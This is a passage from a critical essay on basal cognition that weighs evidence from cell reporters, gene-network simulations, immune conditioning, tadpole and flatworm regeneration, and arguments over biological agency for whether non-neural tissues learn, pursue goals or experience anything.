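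Very little machinery is needed for a preference for spaced pulses. The response to TPA was about as strong after three minutes of exposure as after four hours, which suggests that the cells react mainly to the start of a pulse. Suppose that each start makes one unit of some product, which slowly decays, and that the trigger needs a few minutes to reset. Two starts separated by T minutes then leave

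S(T) = e^(−T/60) + (1 − e^(−T/5)).

The first term is what remains of the first unit, and the second is how far the trigger has reset. With made-up time constants of 60 and 5 minutes, S is 1.00 with no gap, 1.71 with a ten-minute gap and 1.60 with a thirty-minute gap. Real cells are more complicated, since two pulses were not enough for them. But *Engineering Basal Cognition* proposes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitization and the spacing effect, so none of the three requires anything like a brain, or even a very complex cell.

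### What a reporter gene shows about memory

The glow shows that a pattern of chemical pulses still affects gene activity a day later. It doesn't show whether the cell uses this lasting effect or will respond differently to the next pulse. Kukushkin and colleagues leave the second question to future studies.

*Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, the team's account for general readers, calls the reporter a "memory gene". CREB matters for memory in the brain, and Lissek (2025) includes it among the candidate mechanisms for learning in single cells. But it has many other functions. When a person fasts, for example, the hormone glucagon activates CREB in the liver, which helps switch on genes for making sugar. Active CREB in a kidney cell is therefore poor evidence of memory unless something else about the cell's response also suggests memory.

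Neuroscientists commonly define memory as whatever remains of an experience and changes later behaviour. Kukushkin objects that this definition is arbitrary. If a sea slug learns from a shock and someone then dissects out its neurons, the neurons can't produce a flinch, but they still carry the change. The objection seems right. Still, we call the change a memory because we know what it did in the whole slug, and nobody has yet found that the trace in a kidney cell does anything comparable. The neuroscientist Sam Gershman went further, telling Quanta Magazine that a footprint is a memory. By that definition organs have memories, but so does mud, so finding memory in an organ wouldn't help show that it has a mind.

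A less famous example in the team's article is better evidence. Insulin-producing cells in the pancreas received two 20-minute pulses of glucose, 20 minutes apart, and released about twice as much insulin during the second pulse as during the first. This is a simple case of sensitization in cells from an organ. The earlier experience changes a later response, and the body needs that response.

*Consciousness emerges from temporal integration across biological scales* (2026) treats the spacing experiment as support for a theory of consciousness, but the result, even as the paper describes it, has no bearing on whether the cells experience anything. The paper also says that cells given massed stimulation did not activate memory genes at all. They did, though less strongly. In the kidney cells, a massed pulse of TPA still raised luciferase above the untreated level a day later.

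### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes and gene products that switch one another on and off. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) treat such networks as agents that researchers can study with the methods of behavioural science. The evidence that these networks can be conditioned comes from computer simulations.

Surama Biswas, Levin and others began in 2021 with models in which each gene is either on or off. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (Biswas, Clawson and Levin, 2022) moved to models with continuous levels, using 35 published models of biological networks. Some of these include proteins and other molecules as well as genes. Each molecule is a node, and a differential equation gives the rate at which its level changes.

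A test of conditioning needs three nodes: an unconditioned stimulus, a neutral stimulus and a response. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier modelling study, suggests what these might be in a real cell. Heat or a toxic chemical, which sets off a broad stress response, could be the unconditioned stimulus, and something that the cell barely reacts to could be the neutral one. Biswas and colleagues instead tried every possible assignment. A network of n nodes has n(n − 1)(n − 2) of them, which is 6 for three nodes and 720 for ten. For each assignment, the test for associative memory works like this:

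1. Run the model undisturbed and record the highest and lowest level of every node.
2. Hold the unconditioned node at 100 times its highest level, or a hundredth of its lowest. The average level of the response node must at least double or halve.
3. Do the same to the neutral node alone. The response node must not react.
4. Hold both stimulus nodes at their altered levels together.
5. Stimulate the neutral node alone again. If the response node now doubles or halves compared with the preceding rest period, the network has formed an association.

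Biswas and colleagues counted five kinds of memory, and 31 of the 35 networks showed at least one. Those 31 did not necessarily pass the test above, because the simplest kind requires only that the response continues after the unconditioned stimulus stops, as a light stays on after someone presses the switch. Thirty networks had this kind.

Another of the five, "transfer memory", means that stimulating the unconditioned node alone makes the neutral node effective. In an animal experiment, this result would undermine a claim of associative learning because it would show that the pairing was unnecessary. So a simulated association is convincing only if the same three nodes do not also show transfer memory. The procedure also has no condition in which both stimuli occur at unrelated times.

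The simulated memories were fairly robust in some ways. Just over half of the networks kept the same number of memories when the researchers weakened the stimuli to 10 or 50 times baseline, and most memories survived random noise. Habituation appeared in 27 networks, and in 17 of these, stimulating another node could stop it. This resembles the test psychologists use to rule out exhaustion as the cause of habituation.

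In another way they were very fragile. Every network the researchers tested lost both associations when it was trained on one and then on a second. A dog, by contrast, can learn to respond to a whistle without forgetting what it learned about a bell.

Biswas and colleagues compared the biological networks with 500 random ones of similar size and connectivity. They found that most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, and suggested that evolution may have favoured memory. However, the random networks all used one generic equation for gene regulation, while the biological models used equations for particular chemical reactions, so some of the difference could come from the equations.

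Training changes none of the connections in these models. A strong enough push can move a network from one stable pattern of activity to another, and in its new pattern it may react to a node that it previously ignored. This is a valid way to store information. But the models leave out the rest of the cell, and holding a molecule at 100 times its normal maximum may be impossible in a living cell. *Re-training molecular networks*, a Templeton World Charity Foundation page about a grant for this work, describes what the discovery could do for medicine "if verified in the lab".

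### Causal emergence after training

Levin sometimes cites causal emergence as one reason for attributing consciousness. It measures how much the present state of a whole system predicts about its future that the parts, taken one at a time, do not. For example, two switches might each flip at random, except that if they match now they will match a moment later, and if they differ now they will still differ. You can't predict anything about the next moment from one switch alone, but if you know the state of both, you can predict whether they will match.

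Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, simulated conditioning in 29 networks, measured causal emergence before, during and after training, and found that it increased. The networks fell into five groups by how causal emergence changed, and these groups were related to biological categories but not to the usual descriptions of network structure. The researchers conclude that learning can make an agent more real as something over and above its parts.

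Two other studies suggest caution about this conclusion. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) includes an analysis of recordings from two brain regions in rats learning a spatial task. Causal emergence fell in the early sessions and rose only later, so it doesn't rise steadily as an animal learns. In *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, further stimuli erased what simulated networks had learned without removing the gains in causal emergence. If the gains can outlast the memory, they don't measure what the network remembers. They may reflect a change in how its parts interact, but that would be far from enough to make the network an agent with a point of view.

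### Immune memory and conditioned immunity

The immune system is the clearest case of memory outside the brain. Measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1781 and did not return until 1846. The Danish physician Peter Panum found that people who had caught it in 1781 did not catch it again 65 years later.

Immune memory works by selection. Each B cell, a kind of white blood cell, makes antibodies of a single shape, and random shuffling of genes gives the body a huge variety of these cells before any infection. When a virus arrives, the cells whose antibodies fit it multiply. Their descendants mutate, those with the best fit multiply most, and some survive as memory cells. If the same virus returns, the body responds faster and more strongly.

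This memory is specific, since immunity to measles gives no protection against mumps. Researchers can transfer it by moving immune cells from one mouse to another that has never been exposed to the infection, which is good evidence that the memory is in those cells and not in the first mouse's brain. Other immune cells have a less specific memory. After the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, for example, some of them respond more strongly to unrelated microbes for months, much as in sensitization.

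Neither kind of record links one event to another the way Pavlov's dog linked the bell to the food. We can also infer little about other organs from immune memory, because liver and kidney cells do not rearrange their genes to make antibodies.

The psychologist Robert Ader and the immunologist Nicholas Cohen found associative learning that affected immunity. In their 1975 experiment, rats drank water sweetened with saccharin and then received cyclophosphamide, a drug that causes nausea and suppresses the immune system. Three days later, the researchers injected the rats with sheep's red blood cells, which normally make rats produce antibodies. Rats that tasted saccharin again around the time of this injection produced fewer antibodies than trained rats that did not taste it again, and fewer than rats that had never received saccharin and the drug together.

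The nausea was a possible confound, because a taste that reminds a rat of being ill might cause stress, and stress can weaken immunity. Ader and Cohen therefore trained other rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea but does not suppress the immune system. These rats also learned to avoid saccharin, but their antibody levels did not fall.

The rats had learned an association with the taste of saccharin that changed their immune response, but the spleen cannot taste. In later work with a different immunosuppressive drug, Gustavo Pacheco-López and colleagues (2005) found that damage to the insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste, prevented rats from acquiring the conditioned response, and from producing it if they had already been trained. Michael Exton and colleagues found that cutting the nerves to the spleen also blocked the response. The brain probably learned the association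 and sent its effects to the spleen through nerves.

To show that immune tissue can do this alone, researchers would have to isolate the tissue, expose it to a neutral chemical together with a suppressive one, and wash both out. The neutral chemical would then have to suppress the response by itself. As a control, other samples would need to receive the two chemicals at unrelated times. This experiment would test Levin's view much more directly than the experiments on whole rats do.

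### Reward and regulation

Reward learning matters more for the argument than habituation does, because reward brings in something like valence, the goodness or badness of a state. Most theories of reward learning use a prediction error, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. In the simplest version,

V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old),

where V is the expected reward for an action, r is the reward that follows it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Once rewards match expectations, learning stops.

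It isn't obvious what could count as a reward for a liver. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) proposed an answer that applies to any system with set points. They measure how far the body's internal variables are from their set points as

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current value of a variable such as temperature or blood sugar, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for a change is the reduction in this distance:

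r = D(before) − D(after).

When there is one variable and n and m both equal 1, D is the difference between the variable's current value and its set point. The formula has no term for pleasure, so it could describe an organ that feels nothing.

An organ can keep a variable near its set point without learning from reward. Suppose the set point for blood sugar is 100 and a daily meal adds 40, always preceded by the same hormone signal. A *regulator* ignores the signal. When sugar rises to 140, it removes half the excess every half hour, giving 120, 110 and 105, and it does the same a year later. It corrects errors but never changes its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do.

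A *learner* has the same correction mechanism, but when the signal arrives it can either wait or store sugar early. Storing early removes 30 units just as the meal comes in. The learner starts with an expected reward of 0 for both actions, tries each once, and then chooses whichever has the higher expected reward. The learning rate is 0.5. From day 5, the experimenter gives the signal without the meal.

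| Day | Meal | Regulator's sugar level | Learner's action | Learner's sugar level | Reward | V for waiting | V for storing early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 140 | Waits | 140 | −40 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 140 | Stores early | 110 | −10 | −20 | −5 |
| 3 | Yes | 140 | Stores early | 110 | −10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| 4 | Yes | 140 | Stores early | 110 | −10 | −20 | −8.8 |
| 5 | No | 100 | Stores early | 70 | −30 | −20 | −19.4 |
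| 6 | No | 100 | Stores early | 70 | −30 | −20 | −24.7 |
| 7 | No | 100 | Waits | 100 | 0 | −10 | −24.7 |

The learner keeps sugar closer to the set point than the regulator does while meals arrive. The best evidence that it has learned, though, is that on days 5 and 6 it lowers its sugar for a meal that never comes, a mistake the regulator never makes. The learner then stops making this mistake, whereas a system that had evolved to store sugar whenever the signal arrives would lower its sugar from the first day and keep doing so however often the meal failed to appear.

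The human body does anticipate meals in roughly this way. The sight and taste of food can trigger a small release of insulin before sugar reaches the blood. But the brain triggers this release through the vagus nerve, so it is not evidence that the pancreas has learned to anticipate meals.

No published experiment appears to show an organ without neurons, separated from the nervous system, learning from the consequences of its actions. The spinal cord and the gut's own nervous system are better candidates, but both contain neurons. According to the Templeton page, gene network models are capable of operant conditioning, another name for reward learning, but again in simulations. None of the five kinds of memory that Biswas and colleagues tested in 2022 depends on the consequences of an action.

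A researcher could test whether liver tissue learns from reward by keeping slices of liver alive and giving one slice extra nutrients whenever it releases more of a chosen substance. A second slice would get the same nutrients at the same moments, regardless of what it releases. If only the first slice increased its release, and then decreased it when the nutrients were given for releasing less, it would be hard to deny that it had learned from reward. A negative result would not prove that livers can't learn, since the researcher might have chosen the wrong substance or timescale.

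### Whether refusing the word "learning" is a double standard

Rouleau and Levin argue that scientists apply a double standard to slime moulds and other systems without neurons. As evidence, they point out that immunologists already speak of learning and memory with little controversy. They also argue that if neuroscience's tools work equally well on other tissues, science should perhaps drop the boundary between neurons and other cells.

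The history of the field partly supports them. Gershman and colleagues argue that Gelber's work was forgotten because of an orthodoxy that single cells cannot learn, and Jennings's work was neglected for decades partly because of a test on the wrong species. It is a double standard to demand better controls in experiments on paramecia than in experiments on rats.

When *Escherichia coli* enters a mammal's gut, the temperature rises before oxygen falls, and warmth alone makes the bacterium begin to adjust to low oxygen. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) calls this "temporal associative learning". Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, reject that description because natural selection made the link and no individual bacterium has to learn it. Mutations that happened to connect the two responses spread because the two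 conditions so often occurred together. When Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008) reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen in the laboratory, the link weakened over generations of bacteria, not within the life of one.

Biologists make the same distinction for animals. A spider can build its first web without practice, and they call that instinct, however well suited the web is to catching flies. They apply the same standard to *E. coli* when they refuse to say that it has learned. The test for spiders, bacteria and livers is whether the behavior came from the individual's own experience.

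Robinson and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that an individual bacterium makes no choices because its current state determines its "decisions" and a fairly simple set of equations describes the whole process. But a neuron's state also determines what it does next, and equations describe neurons quite well. They also accept that a swimming bacterium compares present conditions with those of a moment ago, which is a short-term memory even if it takes only a few molecules. Their separate point, that cognition in a cell would not show that the cell is conscious, doesn't depend on this argument.

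Kukushkin would assume that all cells memorize in the same way until someone shows a difference. That is a sensible working assumption about the chemistry, since so much of it is shared, but much less sensible about abilities, because kidney cells and neurons can use the same CREB pathway without being able to learn the same things. Rouleau and Levin are right that the standard should be the same for every system. A test of learning in a liver should therefore include the paired, unpaired and reversed training that psychologists would require for a rat, which nobody seems to have tried yet.

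## Problem solving by growing and self-regulating tissues

Much of Levin's best-known evidence comes from embryos and regenerating animals, whose tissues often develop normal anatomy from an abnormal starting point. Feedback control can explain most of these results, and no experiment has yet shown a tissue planning how to reach its goal.

### The same end by different means

Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik, in *Mind Everywhere* (2026), define intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. They take the definition from William James, who compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and get no further. Romeo also takes the shortest path to Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs over it. James treated this ability to change path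 while pursuing a fixed end as a mark of mind.

Levin and Resnik set the minimum lower than Romeo does. They credit a system with some intelligence if it keeps working towards a goal despite difficulties (persistence) and can reach the goal from different starting points (plasticity). A household thermostat qualifies, but a chunk of granite does not. They also list many further abilities, including learning, planning, language and morality. Consciousness is one of these, so a system could have many of the others without it.

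Levin describes tissues as moving through a morphospace, the space of possible anatomical shapes, because they mostly don't travel towards their goals as Romeo does. In the 1960s, the palaeontologist David Raup showed that a few numbers, such as how fast the spiral widens, can describe most coiled shells. Each shell is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number. For a tadpole's face, the numbers might include the angle of the mouth and the ratio of an eye's length to its width. As the face grows, its point moves. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) defines intelligence as competence in navigating any such space towards desirable regions without getting trapped in a local minimum. In a local minimum, such as the one that traps the filings behind the card, every small step makes things worse, although a better place exists further away.

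A melting snowman also moves through morphospace, and it becomes a puddle whatever shape it had before. Reliably reaching the same end point is therefore not enough to count as navigation.

Levin compares goals by their size. A system's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time covered by the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or be affected by it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar responds to nearby conditions over a few seconds, while a person can work for something that will happen only after her death. Levin thinks that cells gain a larger cone when they join into a tissue. A single cell keeps its own acidity steady, but the cells in a salamander's stump regrow a whole limb and stop when it is complete. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* describes an evolutionary sequence from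 simple homeostasis, through memory and anticipation, to large goals of this kind.

The size of what a system regulates is a poor guide to its intelligence, though. A thermostat in a cathedral controls far more air than one in a bedroom but is no more intelligent. The regrown limb shows only how large the result is, so to measure a tissue's light cone, researchers would have to find out which distant or future conditions make it act.

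### Scrambled faces and giant cells

In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported that frog embryos with disturbed ion transport grew into tadpoles with misshapen and misplaced facial structures. Over the next few months, the jaws and gill arches became much more normal. The misplaced structures moved differently from the same structures in untreated tadpoles. The parts of the face therefore can't each simply move a set distance in a set direction, because a misplaced jaw would then have ended up in the wrong place. Levin's *Bioelectric networks* (2023) describes the organs as taking new paths and travelling different distances "as needed".

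Tadpoles' ability to correct facial defects has limits. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin exposed frog embryos to one of two drugs and later compared their faces with those of untreated tadpoles, using 24 to 30 animals in each group (*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, 2025). The defects caused by thioridazine largely disappeared. Eye shape and mouth angle no longer differed significantly from those of untreated tadpoles, though two jaw cartilages remained slightly too close together. The defects caused by ivermectin persisted or got worse, and one of these cartilages became more abnormal in every animal.

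The ivermectin result shows that tadpoles can't reach a normal face from every starting point. There may still have been a goal, since the drug may have damaged whatever corrects the face. Jones and colleagues also found that the tadpoles that recovered had extra nerve branches, while those that didn't had too few. If nerves help to organise the repair, non-neural tissue isn't doing it alone. Whether they do is uncertain, because some nerves in the ivermectin group recovered and the faces still did not.

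Newts provide a more striking example of reaching the same result by different means. In the 1940s, Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which make cells larger. The newts had fewer cells, so they were about the normal size, as were their kidney tubules. In a normal newt, several cells form a ring around the tubule's central channel. When the cells were very large, a single cell bent round to enclose the channel. Levin emphasises that the two arrangements depend on different mechanisms, the first on cooperation between cells and the second on the bending of a cell's internal skeleton.

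A simple rule could produce much of this. Suppose the ring has a circumference of 60 micrometres and cells join it until it closes. It will take six cells 10 micrometres wide or two cells 30 micrometres wide, while a single 60-micrometre cell will have to wrap round and meet itself. The rule explains why the number of cells changes, but not why the circumference stays at 60. Fluid pressure or tension in the surrounding tissue might fix it, or the cells might somehow measure it. To find out, one could change the pressure in a growing tubule and see whether the cells restored its size. The newts with giant cells fit James's definition whichever explanation is right, which suggests that the definition also covers many things that are not minds.

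### How cells signal with voltage

The other experiments depend on electrical signals. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* explains that most animal cells have a voltage across their outer membrane, including cells that cannot fire like neurons. The inside is usually negative. A cell is *polarised* when the voltage is large and becomes *depolarised* when it moves towards zero. The voltage depends on the concentrations of ions on each side and on how easily each ion can cross, so a cell can change it by opening, closing or making ion channels.

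Gap junctions are channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. They allow ions and small molecules to pass directly from one cell to the next. In a simple model, the voltage Vᵢ of cell i changes according to

C · dVᵢ/dt = Σₖ gₖ(Eₖ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ).

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. In the first sum, gₖ is how easily ion k crosses the membrane, and Eₖ is the voltage at which its net flow would stop. This sum pulls the cell towards the voltage its own channels would produce alone. In the second, Gᵢⱼ is the strength of the gap junctions with neighbour j, which pull the cell towards that neighbour's voltage. Strong junctions give a group of cells a shared voltage, and blocking them lets each cell settle at its own.

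Voltage can have a lasting effect on anatomy only if it changes gene activity. *Multicellular adaptation to electrophysiological perturbations analyzed by deterministic and stochastic bioelectrical models* (Cervera, Levin and Mafe, 2024) describes two of the ways this can happen. Voltage affects how much calcium enters a cell and where signalling molecules such as serotonin go, and both can alter which genes are active.

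Neurons use all of this machinery, including ion channels, gap junctions (which neuroscientists call electrical synapses) and serotonin. They also send brief pulses along fibres to particular distant cells, through connections that can each strengthen or weaken independently. Most other cells influence mainly their neighbours, and changes that depend on gene activity take hours. Levin and Resnik see the nervous system as a faster and more elaborate version of the older arrangement.

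One result of this signalling is what Levin calls the electric face, a pattern of voltages that appears in a frog embryo before its face develops. According to *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, changing the pattern changes the face in predictable ways, and such patterns store rough anatomical set points. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because a control system compares a set point with the current state, and the pattern could shape the face without any such comparison, as a stencil determines where paint goes. There would be better evidence of a set point if researchers changed the voltages after the face had formed and the face then remodelled itself to match.

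### Extra eyes and extra heads

Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos*, describe a strongly polarised patch that marks where each of a frog's eyes will form. When they made embryos produce a depolarising channel, eye development went wrong, mainly on the right. Levin's laboratory also changed the voltage of cells elsewhere in the embryo, and complete eyes grew in places such as the gut. In *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change*, the laboratory looked for the genes that depolarisation affects. It used two very different channels with the same electrical effect, to check that voltage was responsible and not one particular protein.

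The eyes show that a change of voltage can start cells building a whole organ. Geneticists had already found that one gene can do the same. In 1995, Walter Gehring's laboratory grew eyes on the legs and wings of fruit flies by activating the gene *eyeless* there. In both cases, a simple signal sets off a long developmental process that the cells can already carry out. This isn't a case of reaching one goal by different means, because a tadpole pursuing normal anatomy ought to get rid of an eye in its gut.

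Levin would say that the experimenters had rewritten the tissue's goal. This could be true, but it is hard to test, because he could say the tissue is pursuing its old goal if it removes the eye and a new one if it keeps the eye. To test the claim, researchers need a way to identify the goal before they see the result.

Experiments on flatworms come closer to providing one. The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* can regrow its head and tail from a fragment of its body. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes what happens when researchers briefly block the gap junctions in such fragments. Some worms grow a head at each end, and if researchers then cut off both heads in plain water, two heads grow again. Neither leftover drug nor mutation seems to be the cause. In tests on a related species, *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific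 Head Anatomies* reports that the blocker octanol became undetectable within hours of washing and that it does not alter the worms' DNA sequence.

Octanol gave some worms of that second species heads shaped like those of other flatworms. These heads returned to their normal shape within weeks, so a flatworm's body can correct its head shape yet keep an abnormal number of heads.

Fallon Durant and colleagues (2017) found that many treated worms looked normal, with one head, but when the researchers cut them again in plain water, about a quarter grew two. These worms also had an abnormal voltage pattern before the second cut. The tissue thus carried a lasting change that affected its later growth, which makes it a better case of memory than the glowing kidney cells, where nobody showed a later effect. However, a switch with two stable positions could store this much information. Flatworms also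 have a brain and nerve cords, and drugs that interfere with signalling by serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can also produce headless and two-headed worms, so the memory may depend partly on the nervous system.

### Flatworms in barium

Barium blocks potassium channels. Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues reported in 2019 that flatworms kept in a barium chloride solution lose their heads, then grow new ones that tolerate it. Levin and Resnik present barium as a completely new problem, which the worms solve by finding "just a handful of genes" to make more active. The worms have tens of thousands of genes, so trying combinations at random would take far too long.

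The 2019 study pooled worms together and had no control for the changes that regrowing a head causes by itself. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, dealt with both problems. They kept each worm by itself, 50 in barium and 35 in plain water. After 23 days, they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown heads in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six that had grown from tail pieces in plain water. Compared with the intact worms, the barium worms differed in the activity of 132 of about 39,700 genes, and the worms grown from tails differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so adapting to barium involves more than regrowing a head. Many of the changes involved the movement of ions.

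Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar gene activity, and two were different. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that there may be a second solution, but admit that two worms are too few to establish it. Some worms also died, and the team sampled only those that had fully regrown. The survivors would look much like this whether the worms had tried many different responses and only one or two had worked, or every worm had made the same automatic response and some had been too weak to survive.

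Cervera and colleagues show how cells could find the right response without any search. A simplified version uses made-up conductances. Suppose that potassium channels with five units of conductance pull a cell towards −60 millivolts, while other channels with one unit pull it towards 0. The cell settles at the weighted average,

V = (5 × (−60) + 1 × 0) / 6 = −50 mV.

Barium now blocks four of the five potassium units, and the voltage moves to −30. In the model, the cell makes a "rescue" channel at a rate that depends on voltage:

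r(V) = r₀ / (1 + e^(3|V|/27)),

where r₀ is a constant and V is in millivolts. The change from −50 to −30 increases this rate about ninefold. If the rescue channels also pull the cell towards −60, then by the time they contribute nearly four units of conductance, the voltage is almost back to −50. It cannot return all the way, because production would then fall to its original rate.

The cell only has to respond to a loss of voltage, which also happens for ordinary reasons such as cell division, so it doesn't have to work out which genes counteract barium. Similarly, a thermostat can keep a house warm after a storm breaks a window, even if nobody planned for that storm, because it already corrects drops in temperature.

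This is a simulation with one generic rescue channel, and real worms may do something more complicated. Still, Levin co-wrote it, and it removes the main reason to think that the worms must search through their genes.

### Separating planning from feedback control

A thermostat, a self-correcting tissue and an animal that plans all return to a goal state after a disturbance. Their behavior should differ when the usual correction fails, or when the only way to the goal leads away from it at first.

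| Situation | Thermostat | Tissue with a fixed set point | Animal that plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something disturbs the system | Corrects the temperature | Corrects its shape or voltage | Changes course |
| The usual correction has no effect | Leaves the heating on | Continues, or uses a backup that evolution provided | Tries something else, possibly something new |
| The only route leads away from the goal at first | Does not take it | Takes it only if the detour is a normal part of its development | Takes it if it knows where the route leads |
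| The detour no longer leads to the goal | Has no detour to give up | Takes it anyway | Gives it up after finding this out |

The jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts other spiders, seems to belong in the last column. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson (1997) placed spiders on a platform from which they could see their prey and two raised routes, only one of which led to it. To reach either route, a spider had to climb down instead of approaching the prey directly. The spiders chose the complete route significantly more often than the broken one. A built-in tendency to approach prey cannot explain this, since it would not make them prefer one detour to the other.

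Watson (2023) proposes a similar test for agency in cells and organisms. A system must give up a short-term gain, or tolerate stress, for a larger gain later. Watson adds that the ability to do this is the system's own only if it comes from experience rather than from the system's construction or design. This condition matters because development is full of inherited detours. For example, a caterpillar breaks down much of its body to become a moth, but all caterpillars do this, and they inherit the process rather than learn it from experience.

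The tissue experiments don't pass this test. The tadpoles' faces became more normal, but nobody has shown that they first became less normal because that was the only way to improve. Even if a jaw moved too far and came back, that would not be evidence of planning, since delayed feedback often overshoots, as when someone adjusts a slow shower. A flatworm in barium loses its head before growing a better one, but probably because barium kills the old head, not because losing it is a step towards the new one.

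The barium result could still lead to a more informative experiment. If the rescue channels conduct potassium, a researcher could depolarise the cells by adding potassium to the surrounding fluid instead. This would move the voltage at which potassium stops flowing closer to zero, so extra potassium channels would no longer help. If the cells use simple feedback, they should make the channels anyway and keep making them. If they can assess the results of their own actions, they should stop and try something else.

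### The dispute over biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) that describing a tissue as an agent with goals isn't useful when a feedback explanation is available. They reject the idea that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, selection explains why bodies tend towards useful outcomes and feedback explains how, which leaves nothing for agency to explain. Saying that a wound healed because the tissue had the goal of healing only restates the outcome. It doesn't help explain why some wounds fail to heal or why some damaged tissue becomes a tumour.

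Another argument is that the same behaviour fits many goals. If a stem cell fails to specialise and dies, one could say that it missed its goal or that dying was its goal. Persistence and plasticity don't identify the goal, because animals reliably approach death from many starting points, and objects with mass reliably end up near the ground, without these outcomes being their goals. Researchers can ask a person what she was trying to do, but with a tissue they usually infer the goal from the outcome and then use the goal to explain the outcome.

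DiFrisco and Gawne don't accept that evolutionary continuity makes goals in simple organisms more likely. Birds descend from wingless dinosaurs, but those dinosaurs could not fly "to a lesser degree". They also don't think a whole needs agency to influence its parts. A neuron's channels change its voltage, and the voltage opens and closes the channels, but a biologist learns nothing more about the neuron by crediting its voltage with agency. They add that people readily see intentions where there are none. In a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a screen, and most viewers describe characters who chase or help one another. DiFrisco and Gawne challenge their opponents to name a case in which the concept of agency is more useful to biologists than existing explanations.

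The science writer Philip Ball accepts that claims of agency that no mechanism could explain would need strong evidence, but in *A response to 'Biological agency'* he objects that the critique covers a broad range of views. It misses part of Levin and Resnik's position, since they expect to find a physical mechanism behind every goal. They treat attributing a goal to a tissue as a hypothesis, testable by experiment, about the best way to interact with it.

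Levin arranges ways of changing a system's behavior along an "axis of persuadability". Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts, while a thermostat needs only a new set point. A dog can be trained, and a person may respond to an argument. If a tissue has a stored set point, changing it should change the anatomy without anyone having to direct each cell. Levin and Resnik judge such a hypothesis by how much control it gives for the effort required, and by whether it leads to new discoveries. One of their examples is a 24-hour treatment after which frogs regrew a leg over a year and a half.

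In flatworms that looked normal but could grow two heads when cut again, researchers found an abnormal voltage pattern before the second cut. This is a good answer to the charge that claims about goals are untestable, because it is close to what DiFrisco and Gawne ask for, a sign of the goal other than the outcome. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the voltage pattern is itself a mechanism, and that calling it a goal adds nothing.

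Being able to control tissue growth with a simple signal is weaker evidence. A jukebox plays a whole song for one coin because the song is already stored inside, and cells may similarly need only a brief signal to start building an eye or a leg. A discovery also doesn't prove that the idea behind it was true. Johannes Kepler found his third law of planetary motion while looking for musical harmonies in the heavens. Levin's approach may well lead biologists to experiments that others would not have tried, which is a good reason to pursue it, but each result still needs its own explanation.

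Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, accept that biologists may say the heart is *for* pumping blood, or the liver for cleansing it, because such shorthand is useful and can suggest hypotheses, but they don't consider organs good candidates for having goals. As a test, they imagine moving something to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. Many cells could do this for a while, and so could most whole organisms. An organ generally could not, because it would need a surgeon to reconnect its blood supply. On their view, attributing the organism's goal to an organ therefore confuses a part with the whole.

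The test is useful for identifying biological systems that maintain themselves, but it can't show which organs have minds, because a human brain would fail it as badly as a liver. Bourrat and Barron could answer, without contradiction, that the goals belong to the person and not to her brain, but this would give no reason to treat the liver and the brain differently.

### What useful descriptions show about experience

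Levin and Resnik say they do not address why physical processes should be accompanied by experience. They believe that experience appears at some point on the spectrum of intelligence, but have no clear view of why or how. This is hard to reconcile with Levin's personal view that consciousness extends all the way down the spectrum. In the earlier paper, Levin connects sentience more closely with goal-directed activity, but adds that observers can study only some aspects of sentience from outside.

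The pragmatic reading of mental terms is unsuitable for claims about experience, because whether something is in pain does not depend on how best to predict or control it. On Levin and Resnik's account, a system has a goal whenever the tools of goal-based science are good for predicting and controlling it, and detecting agency depends on the observer. Suppose that doctors could control a liver best by treating it as having goals, and that a chemist then invented a drug that worked better. The liver would move towards the clock on Levin's axis, but if it had been in pain before, the invention would not have made that pain any less real.

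Being an agent does not imply being able to suffer. Levin and Resnik count corporations as agents, and we can often predict what a company will do by supposing that it wants to increase its profits, but few people would conclude that it suffers when it loses money.

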